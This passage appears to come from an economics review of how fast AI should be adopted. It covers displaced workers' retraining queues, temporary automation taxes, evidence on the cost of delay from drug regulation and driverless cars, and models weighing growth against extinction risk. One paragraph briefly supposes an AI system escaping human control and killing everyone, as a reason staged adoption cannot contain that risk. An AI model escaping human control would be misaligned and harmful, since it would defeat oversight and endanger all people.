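People in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability insurance or retiring early, and they take it if it is worth more to them than continuing to wait. Levy Yeyati fits this behaviour to American data. In a 2024 survey of people who had lost their jobs, about 8 percent had left the labour force, ranging from 4 percent of those under 35 to 18 percent of those aged 55 and over. Other research found that ten extra weeks of unemployment benefit lowered a long-term unemployed person's monthly chance of leaving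 the labour force by half a percentage point, from 9.3 percent.

The slower path is set up to match the survey, in which 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force. On the faster path, 26.0 percent leave. In an American labour force of roughly 170 million, the difference would be between nine and ten million people.

Despite this damage, wages in the hiring sectors fall less on the faster path, because fewer people have stayed to compete for the jobs. By the end of the transition, they are about 18 percent below their starting level, compared with 22 percent on the slower path. In a February 2026 version of the model, Levy Yeyati warned that someone who looked only at wages could mistake the smaller fall for a benefit of speed.

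### How large the gain from AI must be

Faster adoption also brings the gains from AI sooner. At the model's discount rate of 4 percent, the faster path is worth about 4.5 extra years of the full gain. Levy Yeyati calculates that, to make up for the extra losses to workers, the full gain must be a 12.0 percent rise in labour productivity if only market output counts, and 7.2 percent for welfare. Both figures are one-off rises in the level of productivity, reached in full once adoption is complete.

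Of the 12.0 points, 8.1 come from the lost output of people who leave the labour force and 3.8 from longer spells between jobs. The welfare figure is lower because people value time outside work. Levy Yeyati sets that value at 58 percent of the earnings they give up, based on an experiment with job applicants.

Most existing estimates of the gain from AI are too small to justify the faster path. An estimate based on the hours workers say AI saves them is 1.4 percent, and the OECD's low and high cases are 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the OECD's high case passes the welfare test, and none of the three passes the output test.

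However, these estimates may be too low for an AI that could take over a third of all work. The work still to be automated is 31.5 percent of labour, and labour earns 60 percent of output in the model, so paying people to do this work costs about 19 percent of output. By a rough calculation, the faster path breaks even in welfare if AI costs 38 percent less than people for the same work, and in output if it costs 63 percent less. Savings of that size seem plausible for software that replaces a whole job.

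### Crowding and capacity

A firm that lays someone off makes the queue longer for everyone else. At the peak of the slower path, one more displaced worker costs the others in the queue 1.29 years of average earnings, or about $95,000 at the $1,420 a week that Levy Yeyati uses as the average. The displaced worker's own transition costs slightly less, at 1.22 years. Five years later, the cost to others is 0.46 years. Postponing the layoff until then would spare other workers 0.83 years of earnings, but the firm has no reason to take this into account. Even a firm that fully compensated its own workers would therefore tend to automate too early.

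More capacity makes speed less costly, though the relationship is not a simple one.

| Capacity (% of workforce placed per year) | Gain needed to break even in welfare | Gain needed to break even in market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66 | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

As retraining capacity shrinks, the required gain first rises and then falls. When capacity is very low, many people give up even on the slower path, so speeding up adds less damage. With half the main scenario's capacity, for example, 24.4 percent of displaced workers leave on the slower path and 45.3 percent on the faster one. A country with poor retraining may therefore gain less from slowing down than one with mediocre retraining, although its workers are worse off at either speed.

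### What the accounting leaves out

Nobody has measured adjustment capacity, and Levy Yeyati presents the values in the table as scenarios. The main scenario implies that the American labour market could place about 4.5 million displaced workers a year. The federal training programme behind the 1.26 figure trained only about 37,000 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, but people also find work in many other ways. The amount of automation is uncertain too. If AI eventually took over 25 percent of work, the gain needed for welfare would fall from 7.2 to 3.8 percent. If AI took over 45 percent, the gain needed would rise to 9.9 percent.

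The model probably overstates the losses in one respect, because it assumes that AI never raises demand for labour in the sectors that are hiring. Wages there can only fall as workers arrive, but cheaper AI services could in fact help those sectors grow. The model also assumes that people who have waited for years still have as long a career ahead of them as when they started, which exaggerates what older workers lose by leaving.

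Other simplifications make the losses look too small. The model counts a dollar lost by someone who is out of work the same as a dollar gained by a shareholder, and it ignores skills that were useful only in the old job.

Levy Yeyati also compares only a few speeds, so the results don't identify the best one. The February version concluded that the best speed is slower than the one the market would produce. The November version more narrowly compares adopting at one date with adopting at a later one.

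### Temporary taxes on automation

Before generative AI, economists studied the speed of automation mostly by asking whether governments should tax it temporarily. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) consider people who keep their jobs while machines become able to do the same work. Competition pushes their pay down to the cost of the machine, so a 10 percent tax on the machine keeps their pay 10 percent higher. The tax becomes less useful as people move to other occupations, and the best rate eventually falls to zero.

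Lehr and Restrepo apply this to routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and assembly work, starting in 1985. Only about 2.7 percent of workers a year moved out of such jobs, and the incomes of those affected fell by 12 percent by 2000. The best tax on automation would have been 7.5 to 10 percent for the first decade and would have declined after that. This tax would have turned a welfare loss of 1 to 3 percent for these workers into no loss or a small gain.

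Adjustment here is much slower than in Levy Yeyati's account. At 2.7 percent a year, half of the workers would still be in the same occupation after 26 years, whereas someone in an uncrowded queue finds new work in ten months. Lehr and Restrepo describe people whose pay is eroding while they are still employed, and Levy Yeyati describes people who have already lost their jobs. If AI mainly erodes pay, only about a quarter of those affected would be able to move during a ten-year delay, and pacing would have to last for decades to do much good.

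Lehr and Restrepo distinguish between taxing a technology and slowing its improvement. Suppose a worker costs $100 and a machine that does the same job costs $90. A tax of 7.5 percent raises the machine's cost to $96.75. The firm still buys it, and the government receives $6.75 that it can pay to households. The tax wastes resources only where a machine was barely cheaper than a worker, for example at $95. If slower research made every machine 7.5 percent more expensive, the extra cost would be a pure loss on each one. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that slower technical progress would have brought no gain in the case of routine jobs, even without a tax. If the aim is to protect workers, this is a reason to pace adoption rather than development.

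*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) finds that even a government that doesn't care about inequality would want firms to automate more slowly, because workers who lose income cannot borrow. A laid-off welder who expects to earn well again in five years might gladly repay $1.50 then to get $1 today, but no bank will lend. A firm that can borrow at 4 percent treats $1 today as worth only $1.22 in five years. Slower automation raises the welder's income now and lowers it later, and the welder gains more from that change than the firm loses.

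They estimate that under the best policy, automation would take 22 years to be half complete instead of 16. The tax would start at about 5 percent, rise to 7 percent over a decade and be close to zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations would gain 0.80 percent in welfare, other workers would lose 0.19 percent, and society as a whole would gain 0.20 percent. An earlier working paper by Beraja and Zorzi put the overall gain at 4 percent, twenty times as much, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

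Age is another reason for a temporary tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, assume that today's routine workers can no longer change occupation, while young people choose theirs knowing that robots are coming. A robot tax helps these workers until they retire and has no purpose afterwards. In a VoxEU column, they put the best rates at 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that.

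*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2018) derives formulas for taxing new technology when the government also has an income tax. The income tax does much of the redistribution, but it treats people whose pay is low because of robots the same as people who earn less because they choose to work less. A technology tax is useful only for the redistribution that the income tax can't do, so the best rate can be small. That rate may even fall as automation and inequality increase. In a later version, Costinot and Werning show that technological progress is always beneficial in their model, even though the government's taxes are imperfect.

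### When firms ignore the customers they lose

Workers are also customers, and two models from 2026 ask what happens when firms automate without considering the spending that disappears. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, each automated task removes spending of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers replace through new jobs or benefits. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and they replace 30 percent of lost pay. Automating the task saves $70 but removes $35 of spending. If the industry has seven equal firms, the one that automates bears only $5 of this, and its rivals bear $30. The tax that makes it bear the full amount, with N firms, is

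τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 35 × 6/7 = $30 per automated task

Each further task is harder to automate than the last. With Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative costs, firms automate 65 percent of tasks without the tax and 35 percent with it. The lower figure also maximises their combined profits. The firms could not hold to an agreement on 35 percent, because each would gain by breaking it. A basic income would not help either, since it raises everyone's spending without changing what a firm gains from automating one more task. Retraining helps in part. If displaced workers recovered 60 percent of their lost pay, the best tax would fall to about $17 and the best level of automation would rise to 50 percent.

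The result depends heavily on how the model counts losses. The industry's output is fixed, so when spending falls, prices fall and buyers get the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count the lower profits and wages as a loss but leave out what buyers gain. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. This assumption matters less, because firms would still automate 61 percent of tasks if owners spent half their profits on them. In a whole economy, a central bank could also respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates.

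*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models an economy that can get stuck with too much automation, even though every firm would do better if all of them kept their staff. Local service firms such as law offices can keep a full team that works with AI, or replace part of it and buy more AI from a supplier outside the region. A full team costs the same whether business is good or bad, but the firm earns more from each sale.

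Suppose, with invented figures, that a full team costs 100 and automation halves that cost. After paying for AI, a firm keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales with a full team and 40 cents without one. Clients outside the region spend 200 on each firm, and workers spend 60 percent of their wages locally. Each firm's profit is then

| | Other firms keep their teams (sales of 260) | Other firms automate (sales of 230) |
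|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | 56 | 38 |
| This firm automates | 54 | 42 |

Each firm wants to do what the others do, whether that is keeping its team or automating. Each earns 56 if all keep their teams and 42 if all automate, but once all have automated, no firm can get back to 56 by rebuilding its team alone. Banerjee and Wang propose a temporary payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams. It costs the government nothing and ends once the teams are back, because firms then prefer to keep them. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, automating is always in a firm's own interest, so the tax has to stay as long as displaced workers fail to replace their lost pay.

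Both outcomes are possible only within a limited range of automation, between 46 and 52 percent of each team with the figures above. The model also depends on payroll staying fixed when sales fall and on AI fees leaving the region, but much of that money would stay in a country with its own AI companies. There is no clear evidence yet for either mechanism. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be the sign to look for, but that layoffs have not been large enough to test this.

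### Paying workers instead of slowing adoption

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a government that could identify and compensate everyone who lost income to automation would have no reason to tax it and could let firms adopt at full speed. The gains cover that compensation only if the technology raises productivity enough. Levy Yeyati's figures imply that the faster path costs about 1.7 years of average earnings per displaced worker. If AI raises productivity by 9.4 percent, the OECD's high case, reaching that gain sooner is worth about 2.2 years of earnings per displaced worker, so the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be ahead. If the gain is 4.1 percent, reaching it sooner is worth only 1.0 year, and no transfer can make everyone better off than on the slower path.

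The cost of slowing adoption rises with the gain from AI, while the cost of compensating workers depends on how many lose their jobs and for how long. The case for fast adoption with compensation is therefore stronger when the technology is very productive, and the case for delay is stronger when it replaces many people for a small saving.

Finding the people who have lost out is difficult in practice. The United States has a programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, but Lehr and Restrepo cite research showing that its payments rise by less than one cent for each dollar of earnings lost to trade. Workers displaced by AI may be even harder to identify, since researchers do not yet agree on how many young people it has kept out of work. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that matching the benefit of their tax with wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per affected worker and require a total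 budget orders of magnitude larger than that of the trade programme. A tax on automating a particular job does not require the government to identify individual workers, because it supports the pay of everyone still doing that job.

Broader programmes avoid the identification problem but have their own drawbacks. When the government can rely only on income taxes and general benefits, Lehr and Restrepo find that the best response combines more generous benefits with a temporary tax on automation. In the model in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, workers themselves would choose lower capital taxes and smaller transfers during the transition, presumably because this encourages investment. Even with these policies, their welfare rises by only 0.7 percent.

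Disability benefits and early retirement encourage people to leave the labour force, while unemployment benefits and supplements for those who take lower-paid jobs encourage them to stay. But people who stay make the queue longer for others, so encouraging people to stay works best when retraining expands too.

Expanding retraining looks like the most promising alternative to delay. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling retraining capacity cuts the cost of the faster path from 1.7 to about 0.8 years of earnings per displaced worker. A government committed to that path should therefore be willing to spend at least $67,000 per displaced worker to double capacity. In the February version, better retraining also raises the best speed of adoption.

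Instructors, courses and recognised qualifications take years to build up. If retraining capacity starts at the main scenario's level and grows by 5 percent a year, the gain needed to justify the faster path falls only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. A temporary slowdown makes the most sense when the government is expanding retraining but job losses would otherwise peak before the new places are ready.

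## What does delay cost?

The cost of delaying a technology depends largely on whether it keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose AI's gain over older methods would be worth $100 billion in its first year and grow by 2.6 percent a year after that. With a discount rate of 4 percent, the total gain would be worth $100 billion/(0.04 − 0.026), or about $7.1 trillion, today. Both rates come from Acemoglu and Lensman's example.

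If a government bans use for a year but laboratories carry on, society loses the first year's gain. After that it has the same technology it would have had anyway. If the laboratories stop too, society also stays a year behind in quality from then on. For a delay of T years, a discount rate ρ and a growth rate g, the shares of total value lost are

Only adoption delayed: 1 − e^(−(ρ − g)T)

Development delayed too: 1 − e^(−ρT)

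| Length of delay | Growth rate | Loss if only adoption waits | Loss if development waits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 1 year | 3.8% | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 2.6% | 13% | 33% |
| 10 years | 3.8% | 2% | 33% |

With growth of 2.6 percent, a one-year delay costs about $99 billion if it affects only adoption and $280 billion if it also affects development. Acemoglu and Lensman noted that delaying the use of a fast-improving technology by a few years loses only a tiny share of its total value. But pausing development loses about 4 percent of that value a year, no matter how fast the technology grows.

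A year's pause in use is therefore worthwhile if it lowers expected harm by more than 1.4 percent of the technology's total value. A year's pause in development has to lower it by more than 3.9 percent, almost three times as much. A pause in development may well reduce harm more, since it also holds back dangerous capabilities. Real policies fall between these two figures, because use also helps AI improve. If half of the improvement came from use, a year's delay in adoption would cost 2.7 percent of the technology's total value.

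### What slower drug approval cost

Medicines provide some of the best evidence on delay. Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to its safety within a fixed period. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused deformities in babies in Europe. Congress responded by requiring proof that new drugs work. It also removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over human trials. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that one company submitted 430 pages for a drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic ten years later.

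After the 1962 Drug Amendments, the number of new chemical formulas reaching the US market fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how much of the fall the law caused, Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, modelled drug introductions using the size of the market and the stock of existing drugs. The model, fitted to data from before the law, predicted about 41 new formulas a year afterwards, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law.

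Peltzman estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million because older drugs faced less price competition. They saved at most $100–150 million on drugs that didn't work. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases. The law also seemed poor at separating good drugs from bad ones, since wasted spending was about the same fraction of new drugs' benefits before and after it. Peltzman thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced similar data.

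At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Senators objected that doctors' purchases are a poor guide to a drug's worth. Peltzman's model accounts for the earlier decline, but his estimates of benefit depend on doctors' purchases and leave out safety. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* discusses other critics' suspicion that chemists were running out of promising ideas.

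A comparison with Britain makes that last explanation less likely. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new formulas as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, although scientists in both countries worked with the same chemistry. The pharmacologist William Wardell examined the missing drugs individually and concluded that Britain had gained from having them sooner. In 1974 an FDA official withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were not missing any significant drug. But Seidman also notes that two of the missing heart drugs were found to have further side effects after British patients began taking them. The evidence that regulation delayed useful drugs is fairly strong, but Peltzman's dollar figures are much less certain.

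### What faster approval gained

From 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees in return for deadlines on its reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews were worth $14–31 billion, equivalent to 140,000–310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. They called this an extreme upper bound, because it assumes that the faster reviews caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

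The two life-year figures measure different things, because the gain is a sum of money, including companies' profits, converted at $100,000 per life-year. At $300,000, the gain would be only 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, which overlaps with the upper bound on the loss. Philipson and Sun compare the gain and the loss in dollars. They put the gain from faster review at $18–31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion, so the gain is still larger.

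The upper bound is also doubtful because it relies on voluntary reports to the FDA from patients, doctors and companies, which miss many harmed patients. For the painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, the reports implied 1,349 deaths. A study of Californian patients led by David Graham of the FDA estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. If 44 percent were fatal and each death shortened a life by 16.2 years, Vioxx alone took between 630,000 and one million life-years, far more than the faster reviews gained. Another FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model.

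Even if Graham's estimate is right, faster review is responsible only for the harm that slower review would have prevented. If a slower review had approved Vioxx a year later and everything else had happened on the same dates, it would have avoided roughly a fifth of the harm, or 125,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is close to the estimated gain. But if heavy use exposed the danger, a later launch might only have meant a later withdrawal. The overall effect of faster review is therefore uncertain and depends heavily on one widely used drug.

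### How strict should a trial be?

A stricter trial approves fewer useless drugs but takes longer and rejects more useful ones. The usual standard gives a drug that doesn't work a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, ask what that chance should be for different diseases. They score severity from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death, and give the side effects of a useless drug a score of 0.07. They assume each drug is as likely to work as not. Adding one patient to each of the treated and untreated groups delays a useful drug, and they set the harm from that delay at 0.004 percent of the harm from rejecting the drug.

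| Disease | Severity | Best number of patients in each half | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a drug that works is about ten times as bad as approving one that doesn't (0.71 against 0.07), so the best trial is short and lenient. Prostate cancer already has good treatments, so approving a useless drug is the worse mistake and the usual standard is too loose. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9–27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

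These results depend on the assumption that half of all drugs work. If only one in ten did, the best figure for pancreatic cancer would fall from 28 to about 9 percent with the same number of patients. That is well above 2.5 percent, so the case for a more lenient standard still holds. The equivalent for AI would be to demand less evidence in places where existing services are failing people badly, such as a region with no radiologists, than in places where they work well.

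By March 2026 the FDA had issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which treats prior beliefs as information from before the study, according to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026).

### Imperfect driverless cars now or better ones later?

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes simulations by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compare two dates for putting driverless cars on sale in the United States.

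| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves simulated 500 futures, varying how fast self-driving cars improve, how fast people buy them and how much people drive. In all 500, early release saved more lives in the long run. The full report also tested a requirement that cars be 75 percent safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes its finding that early release did better in nearly all conditions even in the short term.

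Hardly any of the gain comes from the first years. If cars that are 10 percent safer covered 1 percent of miles, they would save about 37 of the 37,000 people who die on American roads each year. Early release saves more lives because more people own driverless cars by the time the cars are very safe. As a rough check, suppose the driverless share of miles rises in a straight line to 80 percent and stays there. By 2070, early release then gives the equivalent of 24 years of fully driverless travel, and late release gives 12. This two-to-one ratio is close to RAND's ratio of lives saved.

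The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the assumed speed of adoption after a late release. If near-perfect cars reached 80 percent of miles in 15 years instead of 30, the late path would contain 18 such years and the gap would halve. Robotaxi companies might achieve this faster adoption more easily than carmakers, because they don't have to wait for people to replace their own cars.

Kalra and Groves also assume that cars learn mainly by driving many miles, so wide use makes them safer sooner. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, they suggest that policymakers consider how to encourage rapid learning as well as how safe cars are at release. Waymo's injury record suggests that a small fleet running under permits can also become much safer than human drivers.

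A bad crash could also turn the public against the technology. Even if the backlash ended driverless cars for good before they had saved anyone, early release would save more lives on average than later release unless the chance of that backlash was above 47 percent. Kalra thinks the right date is probably between the two extremes. Her husband ran a driverless vehicle company at the time, though RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

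### Why firms may already adopt too slowly

Delay costs society the most when firms are already adopting too slowly. One reason they do is that some of the benefits go to others. Suppose a clinic's neighbours can copy its method for free. If working out the method costs $50,000 and is worth $40,000 to the first clinic and $20,000 to each of five neighbours, they would together be $90,000 better off, but no clinic wants to go first. Driverless cars have a similar problem, since the buyer pays for safety that partly benefits pedestrians and other drivers.

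Another cause is bargaining, because a supplier who pays for a cheaper method may find that customers then demand lower prices and take much of the saving. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) shows that keeping the new method secret may not prevent the problem when both sides can gain a reputation for refusing to compromise.

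In one model, a buyer doesn't know whether a seller has adopted a new production method. Suppose the product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 70 to make with the old method and 10 with the new one. If the buyer thinks the seller has probably adopted, the buyer may be tempted to offer 55. A seller using the new method would still profit at that price, but one using the old method would lose 15 and so holds out, which delays the deal. If every seller expected such low offers, however, adopting might not be profitable. As a result, sellers adopt only some of the time.

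A buyer has enough reason to risk a low offer only if the technology saves a lot, so a better technology can be adopted less often. Pei and Vairo suggest that hold-up may help explain why only 62 percent of large landowning farm households in a sample from Punjab, Pakistan, grew a pest-resistant cotton that lowers costs, though lack of credit is another possible reason. The theory fits AI best where a few large customers dominate, as with suppliers to a supermarket chain.

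Market power can slow adoption in other ways. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer would, because the innovation replaces profits the monopolist already earns. If an old product earns 100 and a new one would earn 130 but require an investment of 40, the monopolist would gain only 30 in earnings and wouldn't invest, while a newcomer who could take over the market would. A dominant AI supplier can also charge so much that some firms with a use for AI don't adopt it.

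Reorganising is also expensive. American factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because owners had to rearrange their buildings around them. Such costs don't by themselves make adoption too slow, since society should also wait if the change would cost more than it brings. Firms adopt too slowly when they pay for the change but can't keep enough of the gain, for example because competitors hire away the staff they have trained.

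Whether a policy should slow firms down or speed them up depends on whether their use of AI does others more harm or more good. If each use of a tool does $6 of harm to outsiders and teaches other firms something worth $8, a $6 tax makes matters worse. Economists have measured few of these effects for AI, so they have not tested the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that the only distortion is damage firms don't pay for.

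### Who pays for delay, and who gains

The people who would have used the technology bear much of the cost of delay. Philipson and colleagues estimated that consumers gained $7–20 billion from faster drug reviews and producers gained $7–11 billion. A company can sometimes recover lost profits with a later product, but a patient who dies before a drug arrives cannot benefit from it.

Established firms may gain from delay if it keeps out competitors. A licence that costs $5 million to obtain is a trivial expense for a company with sales of $10 billion, but half a year's sales for one with $10 million. Grabowski and Vernon found that American drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as regulation raised its cost and risk. Peltzman found that the 1962 law had not hurt drug producers as a group, though he also found it hard to explain the law as a disguised cartel.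 Delay also benefits workers who keep their jobs longer because of it, as the models of retraining queues show.

People harmed by delay are also harder to identify than people harmed by a product. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, told Congress that he could not find one hearing in the agency's history about its failure to approve a drug, while hearings about approvals were too frequent to count. Officials therefore have good reason to ask for another study even when waiting for it would leave patients worse off.

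### Comparing a mistaken delay with a mistaken release

The rule from the two-period example can be rewritten in terms of the two possible mistakes. Let D be the benefits lost by delaying a technology that turns out to be safe, and let H now be how much worse off society is if it releases a dangerous technology than if it waits. If the delay is certain to reveal the danger, and p is again the chance that the technology is dangerous, waiting is better when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × D, or

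p > D / (D + H)

Now apply this to a two-year delay of the AI technology from the start of this section, with an invented H of $1 trillion.

| | Only adoption waits | Development waits too |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay if the technology is safe | $197 billion | $549 billion |
| Wait if the chance of danger is above | 16% | 35% |
| The same, if society can undo three-quarters of the harm | 44% | 69% |

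A pause in development could also prevent harms that a limit on use would not, which would make H larger in the right-hand column. All of these thresholds would rise if the question might still be unsettled after the two years.

The formula also shows how incentives distort the choice. A regulator who expects ten times as much blame for a dollar of visible harm as for a dollar of lost benefit would delay adoption whenever the chance of danger was above 2 percent, instead of 16 percent. A company that received all the benefits but paid for only a tenth of the harm would release the technology unless the chance was above 66 percent.

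## How should delay be weighed against a possible catastrophe?

To compare a mistaken delay with a mistaken release, a planner needs a dollar figure for the harm, and human extinction has no obvious one. A planner who counts only lost output would value a lost year of an American's life at about $40,000, roughly what that person consumes in a year. The values that American regulators use for safety rules imply about $250,000. A planner who counts everyone who might ever live gets a harm so large that almost any delay looks justified. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that acting on this last estimate would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments cannot use it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

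The usual reason for adopting a technology in stages also fails when the risk is extinction. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner can protect most of the economy by letting the technology into only a few sectors. An AI system that escaped human control could kill everyone, including people in sectors that had never used it, leaving nobody to switch back to the old technology. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also counts cases in which people survive but gradually and permanently lose control of their future. Output might keep growing in such a world, so a damage term measured in output could miss the loss entirely.

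### Faster growth against a yearly risk of extinction

Economists avoid some of these problems by measuring both sides in terms of human welfare. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in its final form a year later, imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. Society should keep running it as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States today v is about 6. If the risk is 1 percent a year, running the AI for another year costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption and gains 10 percent, so society should continue. If the risk is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and society should shut the AI down at once. Jones says that he made up both risks, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

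Even at 1 percent, society should stop eventually. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so v rises. How fast it rises depends on relative risk aversion, which also determined whether better information justified caution in Gollier and colleagues' model. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if relative risk aversion is 1, and a quarter as much if it is 2.

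| Relative risk aversion | Years to run the AI | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The drop between the first two rows is large because well-being has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. If it is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c in the model, where c is consumption relative to today. A year is therefore worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7, however much consumption grows.

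### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

Jones also considers an AI that society either adopts or rejects, with a one-time risk of extinction at adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
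|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7 percent risk of catastrophe. It would raise the value of a year from 6 to 7, which would justify a 14 percent risk if incomes were otherwise going to stand still. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which reduces the justified risk to 7 percent.

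This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Jones discounts each future year by 1 percent, and people also have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, so a life at constant well-being is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. Giving up a life worth 50 years for a chance at one worth 67 is worthwhile if the risk of ending up with nothing is below 25 percent, even if nobody gets richer.

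Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cut-off for infinite consumption at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7 to 3 percent, because extinction then destroys more value. If the AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the cut-off from 30 to 91 percent. Part of that rise comes from faster population growth, since fewer people die while the birth rate stays the same. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

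These cut-offs treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree and would want lower cut-offs. His model leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer, which Tom Houlden's extension, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds. A coding error affected Houlden's published table of the best pauses. With the corrected code, from August 2025, some pause is best in certain cases.

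### What reducing the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on safety. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output.

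In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This example counts only people now alive. Also counting one future generation of the same size raises the best spending rate to 29.5 percent.

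Because nobody knows how well spending to reduce the risk would work, Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third, it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The case for spending something is therefore stronger than the case for any particular amount.

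A pause can be assessed like other spending on safety, using the same value of life. In the earlier example, a one-year pause in development cost $280 billion. Spread across 340 million Americans, that cost would be worthwhile if the pause lowered their risk of extinction by more than about one in 12,000. But AI may also save lives. About three million Americans die each year, and if the delayed AI would have prevented 1 percent of those deaths, the pause would cost another $300 billion at the same value per life. The calculation also assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the pause.

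### State hazard and step hazard

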